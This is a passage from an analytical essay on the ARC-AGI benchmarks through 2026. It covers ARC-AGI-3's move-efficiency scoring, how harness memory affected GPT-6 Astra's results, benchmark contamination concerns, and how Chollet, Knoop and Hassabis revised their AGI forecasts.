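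ARC Prize suspects what it calls knowledge overfitting, in which a model that has studied many public ARC tasks can do well on similar hidden tasks without having seen them in training. In ARC-AGI-1, the public tasks were easier than the private ones, which made scores hard to compare. ARC Prize therefore matched the ARC-AGI-2 sets so closely that average human accuracy differed by at most one percentage point. This also made knowledge overfitting easier, because the public tasks are now very similar to the hidden ones.

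In their 2025 paper, Chollet and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, every ARC-AGI-2 task was entirely novel. Each task's complete rule may be new, but a model may have encountered the parts of that rule thousands of times, along with the format and the kind of trick the designers like. *ARC-AGI-3* still says that ARC-AGI-1 rules out memorization because every task is unique, which is true only if memorization means storing whole answers.

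ARC Prize admits that it doesn't know how much this knowledge helps, or whether companies trained on ARC material on purpose. NVARC trained heavily on artificial ARC-style puzzles and still scored only 24 per cent, which suggests that practice alone is not enough. However, NVARC was also far smaller than the commercial models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of size.

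If a model has practised on ARC for a long time, a score of 92.5 per cent is weak evidence of how efficiently it learned over its lifetime, but still good evidence that reasoning models can combine several rules in an arrangement they haven't seen. In June 2024, Chollet asked for a high score from a model whose makers had not tried to anticipate the test, and the 2026 scores don't clearly meet that condition.

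ARC Prize deserves credit for issuing its warning before the benchmark was beaten, rather than as an excuse afterwards. It published the evidence about Deep Think in December 2025, when the best verified score was 54 per cent.

### Chollet's talks in 2025

Chollet argued in several talks that year that the age of scaling was over. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path to AGI* reports on one he gave for the start-up investor Y Combinator. He again argued that scale was not enough, citing GPT-4.5's score of about 10 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 as new evidence, and said the field had turned to test-time adaptation in 2024.

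Chollet compared skill to driving on an existing network of roads, and intelligence to building new roads. Despite o3's success, he still thought the best approach was the hybrid he had recommended in June 2024. He wanted to build it at Ndea, the company he had founded with Knoop, and to give it a growing library of reusable code.

According to The Decoder, he said people consistently score above 95 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. The two people who tested the private tasks did, but the average member of ARC Prize's panel scored 64.2 per cent on the public tasks. His argument about base models doesn't depend on the higher figure, since 10 per cent is far below both.

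Later in the year he spoke at a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. His abstract (Chollet 2025, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*) opens with "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization." Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before any training in reasoning.

For base language models on ARC, the claim *held* through 2025, although "plateaued" is a slightly odd word for models whose scores had never risen very far. If he meant more than that, the claim is *not testable*, because he didn't say how to measure true generalization. A reasoning model's score also depends on both its pretraining and everything that comes after, so outsiders can't tell which part improved.

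The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose by more than 30 points in the three months or so after Chollet made his claim about pretraining. The rise doesn't contradict the claim, but a listener couldn't have predicted it from what he said, and could easily have concluded, wrongly, that progress on novel problems was slowing down.

### Did Chollet lower the meaning of ARC-AGI-1?

On 6 January 2025, 17 days after the o3 announcement, Chollet wrote on Bluesky that people didn't appreciate how simple ARC-AGI-1 was. He said he had designed it as "the simplest, most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible". In his view, failing it showed that a system had almost no ability to adapt to unfamiliar situations, while passing showed that it had some fluid intelligence but revealed "rather little" about how intelligent it was or how close it came to a human.

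Critics accused François Chollet of changing the standard. They could cite the abstract of his 2019 paper, which says that ARC can measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence" and allows fair comparisons of general intelligence between machines and people. They could also cite ARC Prize's June 2024 launch text, which says that a solution to ARC would, at a minimum, open up "a completely new programming paradigm" in which programs generalize perfectly and reliably, and that a solution was on the critical path to AGI.

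Chollet's defenders reply that he had never called ARC a test for AGI. He warned in 2019 that it was imperfect and might contain shortcuts, and he told Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that young children could do the puzzles. His defenders attribute the launch text to Knoop. In the o3 announcement, Chollet says that ARC Prize had repeated "dozens of times this year" that ARC was not an acid test for AGI.

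The defenders are right that ARC Prize never promised to declare AGI at 85 per cent. The 2019 paper placed general intelligence at a level above the one ARC tests, and even in its launch text ARC Prize said only that a solution would be a step towards AGI.

The 2019 paper does not present ARC as the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence. Its abstract offers fair comparisons between machines and people, which a test that only separates no fluid intelligence from some could not support. The fact that children can do the puzzles does not make ARC a low standard for machines, because Chollet's case for ARC was that tasks which are easy for people and hard for machines reveal the most about what machines lack.

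*ARC-AGI-2*, a later paper by Chollet and colleagues, also conflicts with his account. It lists among the flaws of ARC-AGI-1 that it "saturated well before it could capture the full spectrum of human fluid intelligence". It is reasonable to learn this from experience, but if he had set out to make the most basic test possible, he would have planned for early saturation and had no reason to list it as a flaw.

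The January post also gave less weight to a pass on ARC. In 2019 Chollet had expected a machine at human level on ARC to be able to take on a wide range of human work, and in June 2024 he had thought that an honest score of 80 per cent would quite possibly put us on track for AGI. If a pass is only weak evidence of closeness to human intelligence, the 2019 expectation was wrong. He had warned at the time that it might be, and he could have acknowledged that it was.

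The charge is partly fair. Chollet changed his account of what ARC-AGI-1 had been for, and presented the new account as if it had been the plan all along. But he did not change his definition of intelligence or of AGI, and he openly acknowledged that o3 had done something he had thought language models couldn't do.

Replacing a benchmark that machines have beaten is not cheating in itself. Two days after the Bluesky post, ARC Prize (2025) announced that future versions would aim to shrink the gap between people and machines towards zero. This fits Chollet's statement in the o3 announcement that we will know AGI is here when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Under this rule, no single benchmark can show that a system is AGI, only that it isn't yet. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* takes the similar but blunter position that there is no AGI until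 machines have saturated every version of ARC-AGI, and perhaps not even then.

The rule is reasonable as a definition, but a forecaster who relies on it can explain away every pass unless he says beforehand what a pass would mean. ARC Prize did so for ARC-AGI-2 in its launch announcement, which states that to beat the benchmark, a system "must demonstrate both a high level of adaptability and high efficiency". ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now describes both older benchmarks as tests of "passive fluid intelligence". By the standard ARC Prize set in March 2025, a model that scores 92.5 per cent is highly adaptable, unless contamination explains much of its score.

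## 2026: the third ARC benchmark and the hypothesis about action efficiency

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, when commercial models had passed ARC-AGI-1 and were close to passing ARC-AGI-2. It replaces the earlier grid puzzles with 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

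*ARC-AGI-3*, the paper on the benchmark, says the games test exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. One game, cd82, illustrates all four. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the player has a container of paint, and one key rotates the container while another pours the paint. The player has to discover this by trying the keys (exploration), realize that the container must be lined up before pouring (modelling), guess that a picture in the top left corner is the target (goal-setting), and do the turns and pours in the right order (planning). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 understood the rotation by its fourth move and the pouring by its sixth, but it never connected the two.

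Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing video games.

ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept 110 hidden, half in a semi-private set and half reserved for its contest. Unlike the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-2, the hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

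### How the score counts moves

The first two benchmarks recorded only right and wrong answers. ARC-AGI-3 also measures action efficiency, which is the number of moves a system needs to complete a level, compared with a human baseline. The count includes only moves that affect the game, so a model is not penalized for reasoning longer between them.

If h is the human baseline and a is the number of moves the model made, its score for a completed level is

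(h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The formula in the paper seems to apply the cap before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's scoring documentation both give 1.15. For a level with a human baseline of 10 moves, the scores are:

| Model's moves | Level score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 115% (the cap) |
| 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

The paper uses the last row as its example, but that result can't occur on the official leaderboard. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of moves, so it would stop the model in that row after 50 moves and give it a score of zero for the level.

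ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalize brute force, which had done fairly well in a preview contest in 2025. The winning program, which scored 12.58 per cent, used a small neural network to predict which moves would change the screen. It then tried as many of those moves as it could, to find a winning combination by chance.

Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the first level is worth 1/21 of the score and the last is worth 6/21. The final score is the average over all games. A model would therefore score about 0.5 per cent on the 55 semi-private games if it finished the introductory level of six games at human speed and achieved nothing else.

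### Which people the models have to match

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) contrasts a human score of 100 per cent with 0.26 per cent for frontier AI. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out at the time that these numbers measure different things. The 100 per cent means that at least two people finished each game, usually out of about ten who tried it, while the 0.26 per cent is an efficiency score.

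ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives human results for each public game. People finished 145 of 342 attempts (42 per cent) at these games, which are easier than the others.

At launch, the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, and the score for each level was capped at 100 per cent. On 14 April, ARC Prize switched to the median player on each level and raised the cap to 115 per cent, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). It had found that one person's lucky early choice could set an unfairly tight baseline, and that a single poor level could pull down an otherwise excellent run.

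The April revision of the paper uses the new definition, and so does ARC Prize's September analysis of GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that eventually beat the benchmark. The baseline is the median player among those who completed the level. If an even number completed it, the baseline is the slower of the two middle players, so it is the third-best of four players or the slower of two.

The change made little difference to the early scores, adding about half a percentage point by ARC Prize's estimate. In the launch figures, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.25. In the April paper, Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26 to 0.20, which an easier baseline can't explain. When scores are this low, results on a few introductory levels decide the ranking.

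The baseline leaves out everyone who gave up, so it is well above the average tester's performance. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the public game records that the average tester would score 48 per cent. OpenAI stood to benefit from a low figure, but its estimate is consistent with the 42 per cent completion rate. A model that scores 50 per cent is therefore about as good as the average tester.

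### What ARC Prize expected at the launch

The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes the reasoning models of early 2026 as useful but dependent on what they know. It says they can automate work in any field that their training covers well and where a computer can check the answers exactly, but that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the field in this way. A game whose rules and goal are unknown should therefore be very hard for a model and manageable for a person.

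The paper's claim that models had only a limited ability to cope with novel domains fitted both the March scores and the mistakes models made over the following weeks. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent. According to The Decoder, it mistook one game, which was about combining keys, for Breakout and wasted its moves on that theory. This looks a lot like what Chollet described in 2024, when he said that language models fetch a stored program that seems to fit. As a description of the models of its day, the claim *held and was later overtaken*, at least for games like these, in a little over five months.

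ARC Prize also said that a system beats the benchmark when it matches or exceeds human action efficiency on games it sees for the first time, averaged over all the private games. This is a much clearer pass mark than ARC Prize had set for ARC-AGI-2.

It also expected, more specifically, that models would need many more moves than people even after they learned to finish the games. It described this expectation only in September.

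### From under 1 per cent to 62.7

| When | Model | Semi-private score, Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| by July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

When GPT-5.6 Sol came out, The Algorithmic Bridge called its 7.8 per cent score on ARC-AGI-3 "scandalously bad and scandalously good". The score was 18 times that of GPT-5.5, released three months earlier, but still very low for a model that was helping to solve open problems in mathematics. The same article said that models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year if the trend on the chart continued.

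On 3 September, the day OpenAI launched Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 per cent on its Standard harness, the software it uses to test every model in the same way. With a different harness, the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 99.9 per cent. The line on the chart reached the top in time only if the second score counts.

Astra's lower score is almost 15 points above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, even though Astra played harder games. Nobody has published the average tester's score on the semi-private games, but it is unlikely to be higher than on the public ones.

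### What each harness remembers

The two harnesses differ mainly in how much a model can remember from one move to the next.

With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible reply. OpenAI examined this harness in July, after Sol's low score, and found that it discarded all the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could still see a list of past moves with short notes, but not the plans behind them, and had to reinterpret the game every turn.

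The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record holds about 42 screens. In a long game, the model would lose the record of its early experiments, which often reveal what the keys do.

The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that a company built for its own models. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from one request to the next. When the record gets too long, it replaces the old material with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

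OpenAI says these two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent while cutting its output to a sixth. The 38.3 is not comparable with Claude Opus 5's 30.2 per cent, which comes from the harder semi-private games and a different harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* mistakenly compares the two.

A similar mistake spread after Astra's launch. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, and TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage did too. That comparison combines the effects of a better model and a better memory. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

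Astra's results at different settings show how much memory mattered:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, the reasoning setting hardly matters. Astra scored 34 points higher using the adapter with reasoning switched off than using the Standard harness at maximum effort. If the adapter run had no private reasoning to keep, most of the gain must have come from a better record of the game so far.

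ARC Prize's table includes both of the scores OpenAI gave for Astra, 98.6 per cent in its draft for journalists and 99.9 in the published version, for different levels of effort. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* treats the difference as a discrepancy. OpenAI chose the best of six runs, but the worst scored 96.7, so the choice made little difference.

ARC Prize has good reasons to distrust higher scores achieved with special software. Before the launch, it had researchers build a harness around a few public games and then tried it on others. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game, but on another the model scored 0 with or without it. Such software contains its makers' understanding of particular games, and ARC Prize keeps it off the official leaderboard.

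Live Science calls the Provider Adapter proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW says it uses documented features that any developer can call. Both claims can be true, because anyone can pay to use the features with OpenAI's models, but other companies can't add them to their own models.

Before Astra came out, Chollet said in response to OpenAI's July results that software custom-made for the benchmark was off limits, but that general settings available to all customers were fair if the tester reported them and the cost. The 99.9 per cent score counts by that standard. The human testers could also remember their earlier thinking, so the Provider Adapter is arguably better for comparing models with people, and the Standard harness for comparing models with each other. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and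 it will publish both scores from now on.

### The hypothesis that failed

ARC Prize examined the run in which Astra scored 98.6 per cent, using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort. Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels, and averaged 51.7 per cent fewer moves per level. On a level that took the typical successful person 40 moves, a saving of that size would mean finishing in about 19.

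In the same post, ARC Prize says that before the launch it had "hypothesized that action efficiency would remain a dividing line between humans and AI." It had expected that a model might finish a game but need substantially more exploration than a person.

The hypothesis failed in ARC Prize's own test, which used games that ARC Prize had designed and kept hidden, and a baseline it had set five months earlier. Although the hypothesis includes the word "might", its claim about the dividing line is clear enough to grade.

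Neither the launch announcement nor the April paper contains the hypothesis, so there is no earlier statement to compare with this one. We usually have reason to doubt a prediction reported only after the event, but this one was wrong, so ARC Prize had nothing to gain by inventing it and deserves credit for volunteering it.

There were signs before the launch that the hypothesis might be wrong. A team at Duke University had built a harness that let a reasoning model write code to search its own history. The paper reports that this system solved all three of the early public games with about as many moves as people needed. The sample was small and the team knew the games in advance, but here a model that could finish the games did so efficiently.

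ARC Prize now thinks this is the usual pattern. It says brute-force programs still waste moves, but frontier models tend either to fail or to play about as efficiently as people. Once a model understands how a game works, it needs little trial and error. If that is right, the squared formula matters less than its designers expected, because the score for such models mostly depends on how many levels they finish.

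Astra's notes show some of this understanding. It invented a compact notation for each game to record the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its plan. For example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a sequence of changes to the coloured mechanisms in the game s5i5. Astra combined single effects into a model of the whole game and used it to plan, whereas Opus 4.7 had noticed such effects in cd82 but failed to combine them.

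In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find its way, then added programs to fight, to predict the guards' patrols and to check its predictions against the screen. Chollet had expected people would have to build such a hybrid of neural networks and programs, but Astra wrote the programs itself when allowed to run code. It reached its 99.9 per cent without any of this code.

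### How much the move count tells us

In January 2026, before there were any results on the new benchmark, ARC Prize wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* that it hoped the benchmark would allow the first formal comparison of "human and AI action efficiency (i.e., learning efficiency)". In April, it said that the measure "connects directly to the definition of intelligence, skill-acquisition efficiency." It also wrote that we do not yet have AGI and called its data on human players "the receipt".

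If the gap between people and models in April was evidence about their intelligence, so is its absence in September. By the measure that supporters of the efficiency view chose, Astra learned these games more efficiently than the typical person who could finish them. Nobody had reported that of any model on the earlier benchmarks, because they didn't measure how much experience a solver needed.

The comparison with humans is uncertain because the testers might have used fewer moves if they had cared about the count. ARC Prize paid them $5 for each game they finished, with nothing extra for using few moves, and set a soft limit of 20 minutes per game. For a person in a hurry, pressing a key to see what happens is quicker than thinking about it. Astra was not told about the scoring either, but it had no such reason to hurry. An experiment could test this by paying some people to save moves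 and comparing them with the rest.

The switch to the median player also helped Astra. ARC Prize has not said how Astra would compare with the original baseline, the second-best player. Astra needed less than half as many moves as the median player on average, so it would probably have beaten the second-best player on most levels anyway, but that is a guess. ARC Prize made the switch almost five months before Astra, so it can't have been responding to the result.

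The hypothesis was that models would need substantially more moves than people. They used 51.7 per cent fewer, and no plausible correction for either doubt would turn that into substantially more.

### Closed games and expensive moves

After reporting the result, ARC Prize listed the limits of its benchmark. The games are narrow in scope and format. Their rules are deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and each game has a fixed goal. The real world is more complicated and open-ended.

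All of this is true, and it limits what we can infer from the score. A system that quickly learns the rules of a small game may be much slower to learn a job in which the same action works one day and fails the next. But the benchmark had the same limits in March, when ARC Prize used it to show how far models were from people. These limits also don't affect the finding about moves, because people and Astra played the same sort of game.

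The cost is harder to dismiss. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, and the 62.7 per cent run cost about $475 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 for each game they tried, plus the $5 for success. Excluding that $5, the 99.9 per cent run cost about 27 times as much per game as a human tester.

That overstates the difference, because people often failed to finish. If they finish 42 per cent of the games they try, as on the public set, each finished game costs about $35 including the bonus, and Astra costs about ten times that. People presumably finish fewer of the harder semi-private games, which would make the difference smaller.

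ARC Prize also prices the electricity that a brain uses at 0.067 cents per game, half a million times less than the price of using Astra. The two figures are not comparable, because Astra's price covers chips, buildings, staff and perhaps profit as well as power.

Someone who holds the efficiency view will find it difficult to rely on cost. Chollet's 2019 formula leaves out computing power, and the ARC-AGI-3 paper describes an "opinionated decision" to fold data, time, computing power and risk into the single count of moves. The count never really captured computing power, since it excludes any computation a model does between moves. ARC Prize had treated cost per task as a measure of efficiency for ARC-AGI-2 and could have made it part of the ARC-AGI-3 score, but chose moves instead. Returning to cost now would mean changing the measure after the result. High prices may also not last, since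 prices fell quickly on ARC-AGI-1.

### Learning a game quickly after a very long training

The best defense of the efficiency view is that the move count measures only test-time efficiency and leaves out everything Astra learned before the game started. A person who finishes a game in 40 moves may still be a more efficient learner over a lifetime than a model that needs 19.

Priors can matter a lot under the 2019 formula. The quick learner from the earlier example had priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.4, and scored 0.8. Suppose another system needs only half as much experience in the game, 0.2, but its training already contained 0.8 of the solution. It would win easily on a count of moves alone, but with everything else the same, its score under the formula falls to 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.4. The score would be lower still because the system also has less left to work out.

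ARC Prize had already described this danger when it suspected that practice had raised scores on its older benchmarks. The April paper explains how a company could have a model invent tasks in the style of a benchmark, solve them, keep the solutions that a computer can verify, and train on those in a loop. After millions of such tasks, the model has seen so many similar ones that it hardly needs to adapt to a new one.

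It is unclear whether this happened with ARC-AGI-3. The hidden games differ from the public ones by design, so practice helps less than before. But OpenAI had more than five months after the launch to generate games that come without instructions, and outsiders can't inspect Astra's training data. The paper says the official leaderboard will focus on systems nobody has specially prepared for the benchmark, but ARC Prize has no sure way to enforce that on a commercial model.

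The reply is correct about what the score leaves out. Nobody has shown that Astra learns efficiently over its lifetime, and by human standards it almost certainly doesn't. But the reply explains Astra's success much less convincingly. GPT-5.5 had also trained on an enormous amount of text, and it scored 0.43 per cent. Its training even got in the way when it mistook an unfamiliar game for Breakout. A long training history alone doesn't produce quick learning in a new game, so something changed between GPT-5.5 and Astra. The change may have been heavy practice on similar games, or training that made the model better at learning in general, but we can't tell which from the scores.

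If Astra practised on similar games, it should do much worse on a new kind of task that OpenAI had no chance to anticipate. If it has become better at learning, it should do well there too, and its inefficient training would reflect how OpenAI built it rather than limit what it can learn now. Someone who wants a system to learn a new job may not care how much data it was trained on beforehand. Dwarkesh Patel made much the same point to Chollet in 2024.

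### Whether Astra is AGI

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at Astra's launch that people would later date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to Astra itself. ARC Prize disagreed, although its president, Greg Kamradt, praised Astra in OpenAI's announcement as a step change, including in how efficiently it learns. ARC Prize wrote in its report, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Knoop wrote that the evidence to call it AGI was lacking, though Chollet did revise his date for AGI.

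ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. This is the only reply to Astra's score that ARC Prize says it had made about this benchmark beforehand. The statement does not appear in the launch announcement or the April paper, though someone may have made it at the launch event, where Chollet spoke with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The paper does describe the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target" that requires new versions of the test, and Chollet had said since 2024 that passing ARC-AGI-1 would not amount to AGI. It would therefore be unfair to claim that ARC Prize invented this caveat to avoid conceding defeat.

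Other results also give some reason for caution. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 at launch on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. It was better at long office tasks and made fewer things up, but it was worse at customer support for banks and at scientific programming. Artificial Analysis replaced that version of the index the next day, so the exact number means little. But a model that had become a far better learner in general would probably not get worse at several kinds of work.

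These mixed results count against calling Astra AGI on the strength of one benchmark. They also suggest that quick learning in unfamiliar games, which was supposed to come closer to general intelligence than any exam, is weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than the games' makers had hoped.

Results on fifty-five games can show that a system doesn't meet ARC Prize's definition of AGI, but they can't establish that it does. In March they ruled out every model tested, though they no longer rule out Astra with the Provider Adapter.

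ARC Prize says it is exploring what the next generation of benchmarks should measure, including open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and then uses the improvement to improve itself further. Both are important to measure, but every ARC benchmark so far has consisted of tasks that ordinary people find easy, and Chollet's rule for recognizing AGI depends on such tasks. Most people have never made a scientific discovery, and nobody has redesigned their own brain to make themselves more intelligent. If the next benchmark tests these abilities, a model could fail it and still be able to learn everything an ordinary person can.

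## How Chollet and Knoop changed their AGI dates and their view of the risk

Chollet and Knoop agree that Astra is not AGI. But Chollet now expects AGI years sooner than he did when he and Knoop launched ARC Prize, and he reportedly shortened his forecast again because of Astra. Knoop seems never to have named a year. Changes in either man's view of the dangers of AI are much harder to find.

### The dates Chollet gave

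| When | What Chollet said about AGI | Year this implies | Change from the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| before 2025 | about ten years away | about 2034, counting from 2024 | |
| August 2025 | about five years away | about 2030 | about 4 years earlier |
| March 2026 | 2030 or the early 2030s, around the time of ARC-AGI-6 or ARC-AGI-7 | 2030 to about 2033 | between none and 3 years later |
| September 2026 | sooner than he had thought, with no year given | unknown | earlier by an unknown amount |

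The years are approximate because they come from round numbers. "About five years" could mean the most likely year for AGI, or the year by which he thought AGI was more likely than not to have arrived. All the dates are still in the future, so they are *not testable* yet, and for now we can only ask whether he had good reasons for changing them.

Chollet's predicted date for AGI moved about four years earlier, a large change in little more than a year. His estimate of the time remaining fell by five years, from ten to five, but one of those years had simply passed. Someone who predicted 2034 in 2024 and still held that view in August 2025 would have said "nine years".

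The AGI date Chollet gave in March 2026 was no earlier than the one he gave in August 2025, and may have been later, even though models had gone from almost no success on ARC-AGI-2 to 84.6 per cent in between. He may have already expected rapid progress, and so had no reason to change his date. He may also have discounted some of the progress, since ARC Prize suspected that models had practised on ARC-style puzzles and thought that they needed only more engineering to reach a passing score.

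His mention of ARC-AGI-6 or 7 fits the benchmarks' release schedule fairly well. The second and third came out a year apart, and at that pace ARC-AGI-6 would come out in 2029 and ARC-AGI-7 in 2030.

### What he said after Astra

Some accounts of September 2026 say that Chollet halved his timeline, while others say only that progress had been twice as fast as he expected. His post, as a reader copied it into a Hacker News discussion under a comment by intenex, supports only the second version.

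In the post, Chollet recalls that when ARC-AGI-3 came out, someone asked him when a frontier model would saturate it. He answered "in about a year", depending on how much companies explicitly targeted it. Astra took about six months by his count (actually a little over five), so he wrote that progress "happened about 2x faster than I anticipated". He added that the speed of progress would surprise a lot of people.

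This statement is about one benchmark, and the copied text gives no date for AGI. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese summary of an article in The Decoder, reports that he also brought his AGI forecast forward, but gives no new year. The details of posts from those days may also be unreliable. TNW noticed that in one of them Chollet gave Astra's score on the Standard harness as 66 per cent, while ARC Prize's table has 62.7.

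"Twice as fast" means "half the time" if the faster pace continues, but a one-time speedup changes the date much less. Suppose ARC Prize releases each new benchmark when models beat the last one, and each lasts a year, as Chollet expected of ARC-AGI-3. Models would then beat ARC-AGI-7 in March 2031. If each lasts six months instead, they would beat it in September 2028, two and a half years sooner. If only ARC-AGI-3 lasts six months and the later benchmarks last a year each, they would beat it in September 2030, six months sooner. The same news could therefore justify either change, and Chollet does not seem to have said which he made.

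One commenter in the Hacker News discussion asked whether six months is so different from a year. I think this is fair, at least for a casual answer about a new benchmark. Anyone who says "about a year" should expect to be off by a factor of two fairly often, and one such miss is only mild evidence that progress towards AGI is faster in general.

Chollet's forecast about ARC-AGI-3 itself was wrong because the benchmark was beaten too early. He counted this as his own mistake, although he could have made two arguments in his defence and made neither. Another commenter in the discussion quotes a February 2026 post in which Chollet also gave about a year, but warned that scores would "go up fast" if the big laboratories targeted the benchmark. Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI did that, so he could have blamed the miss on targeting. He could also have pointed out that Astra scored only 62.7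 per cent on the Standard harness, where the year he gave still has months left.

### Did he say in advance what would change his mind?

In August 2025, Chollet moved his AGI date from ten years away to five, largely in line with the condition he had set for changing his view. He told Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that language models would have to adapt to truly novel tasks, and by his own account o3 did so that December. He explained the new date by saying that models could now adapt at test time.

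That is how a forecaster ought to behave. The only weakness is that he hadn't said how far such a result would move his AGI date. His condition was about what language models can do, and nobody could have worked out from it that meeting it would make his date four years earlier.

In June 2024 he also said that OpenAI, which later produced the result that did most to shorten his timeline, had probably set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. That is hard to reconcile with his old date. If AGI was then about ten years away, it would have arrived between 2024 and 2029 without OpenAI, which is surprisingly soon for someone who thought the missing part was very hard to find.

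Before September 2026, Chollet had not said that an early pass on ARC-AGI-3 would change his AGI date, and ARC Prize says it had warned that a pass would not prove AGI. But he had made a forecast that could turn out wrong, and when it did, he had reason to think he had underestimated the speed of progress. Changing his date for this reason is weaker than naming a condition beforehand, but much better than explaining the result away.

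As for the March 2026 date, he doesn't seem to have said in advance what would lead him to it.

### Knoop's missing ideas

Knoop has talked about what AGI still needs rather than when it will come. In June 2025 he said in an interview that a lack of new ideas was holding AGI back, not a lack of computing power. According to the summary in TBPN Digest's *Mike Knoop* (2025), his evidence was that ARC-AGI-2 remained unbeaten and that progress had slowed.

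Two months later, Chollet said AGI was about five years away. This is compatible with the earlier statement that ideas were missing, because he could expect researchers to find them by 2030. Chollet and Knoop's own company, Ndea, was looking for them.

Knoop's evidence was out of date within about eight months. By February 2026 the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was above 80 per cent, so his claim that progress had slowed *held and was later overtaken*. His larger claim, that AGI needs new ideas, is *not testable*, because the companies publish too little about their methods and people could disagree indefinitely about whether a better training method counts as a new idea.

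Bauschard (2026) reports in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that, after Astra, Knoop named invention as the major remaining gap, and that ARC-AGI-4 will focus on it. Astra can make sense of an unfamiliar game and pursue a goal in it, but nobody has yet shown that it can come up with a new concept or a research programme of its own.

In 2025, Knoop described the gap as human researchers lacking the ideas needed to build AGI. He now thinks the gap is that models can't come up with such ideas themselves. He deserves some credit for naming this gap before there is a benchmark for it, but it will help forecasters only if ARC Prize also says what score would show that the gap has closed.

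### The head of DeepMind moved just as far

For comparison, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, changed his dates over roughly the same period. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* lists them. In December 2025 he said that AGI could be five to ten years away, or between the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. By May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030, or possibly sooner. That autumn he told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* two to three years, or 2028 to 2029.

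The middle of his range moved forward by four to five years in about ten months. By comparison, Chollet's first change, about four years in just over a year, was not unusually large or fast.

Chollet's dates for AGI were about as early as those of Hassabis, who heads a laboratory that builds language models. In August 2025 Chollet expected AGI in about 2030, which was at the early end of the range Hassabis gave four months later, and in the spring of 2026 their dates were almost the same. Chollet doubted that language models would lead to AGI, but he thought another route could get there fairly soon.

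Hassabis and Chollet don't mean quite the same thing by AGI. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities and reasonably consistent performance, as Bauschard explains, while Chollet means one that learns as efficiently as a person. Hassabis has also admitted that he uses some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. Their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, since both were reacting to much the same models.

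### The 2017 essay against an intelligence explosion

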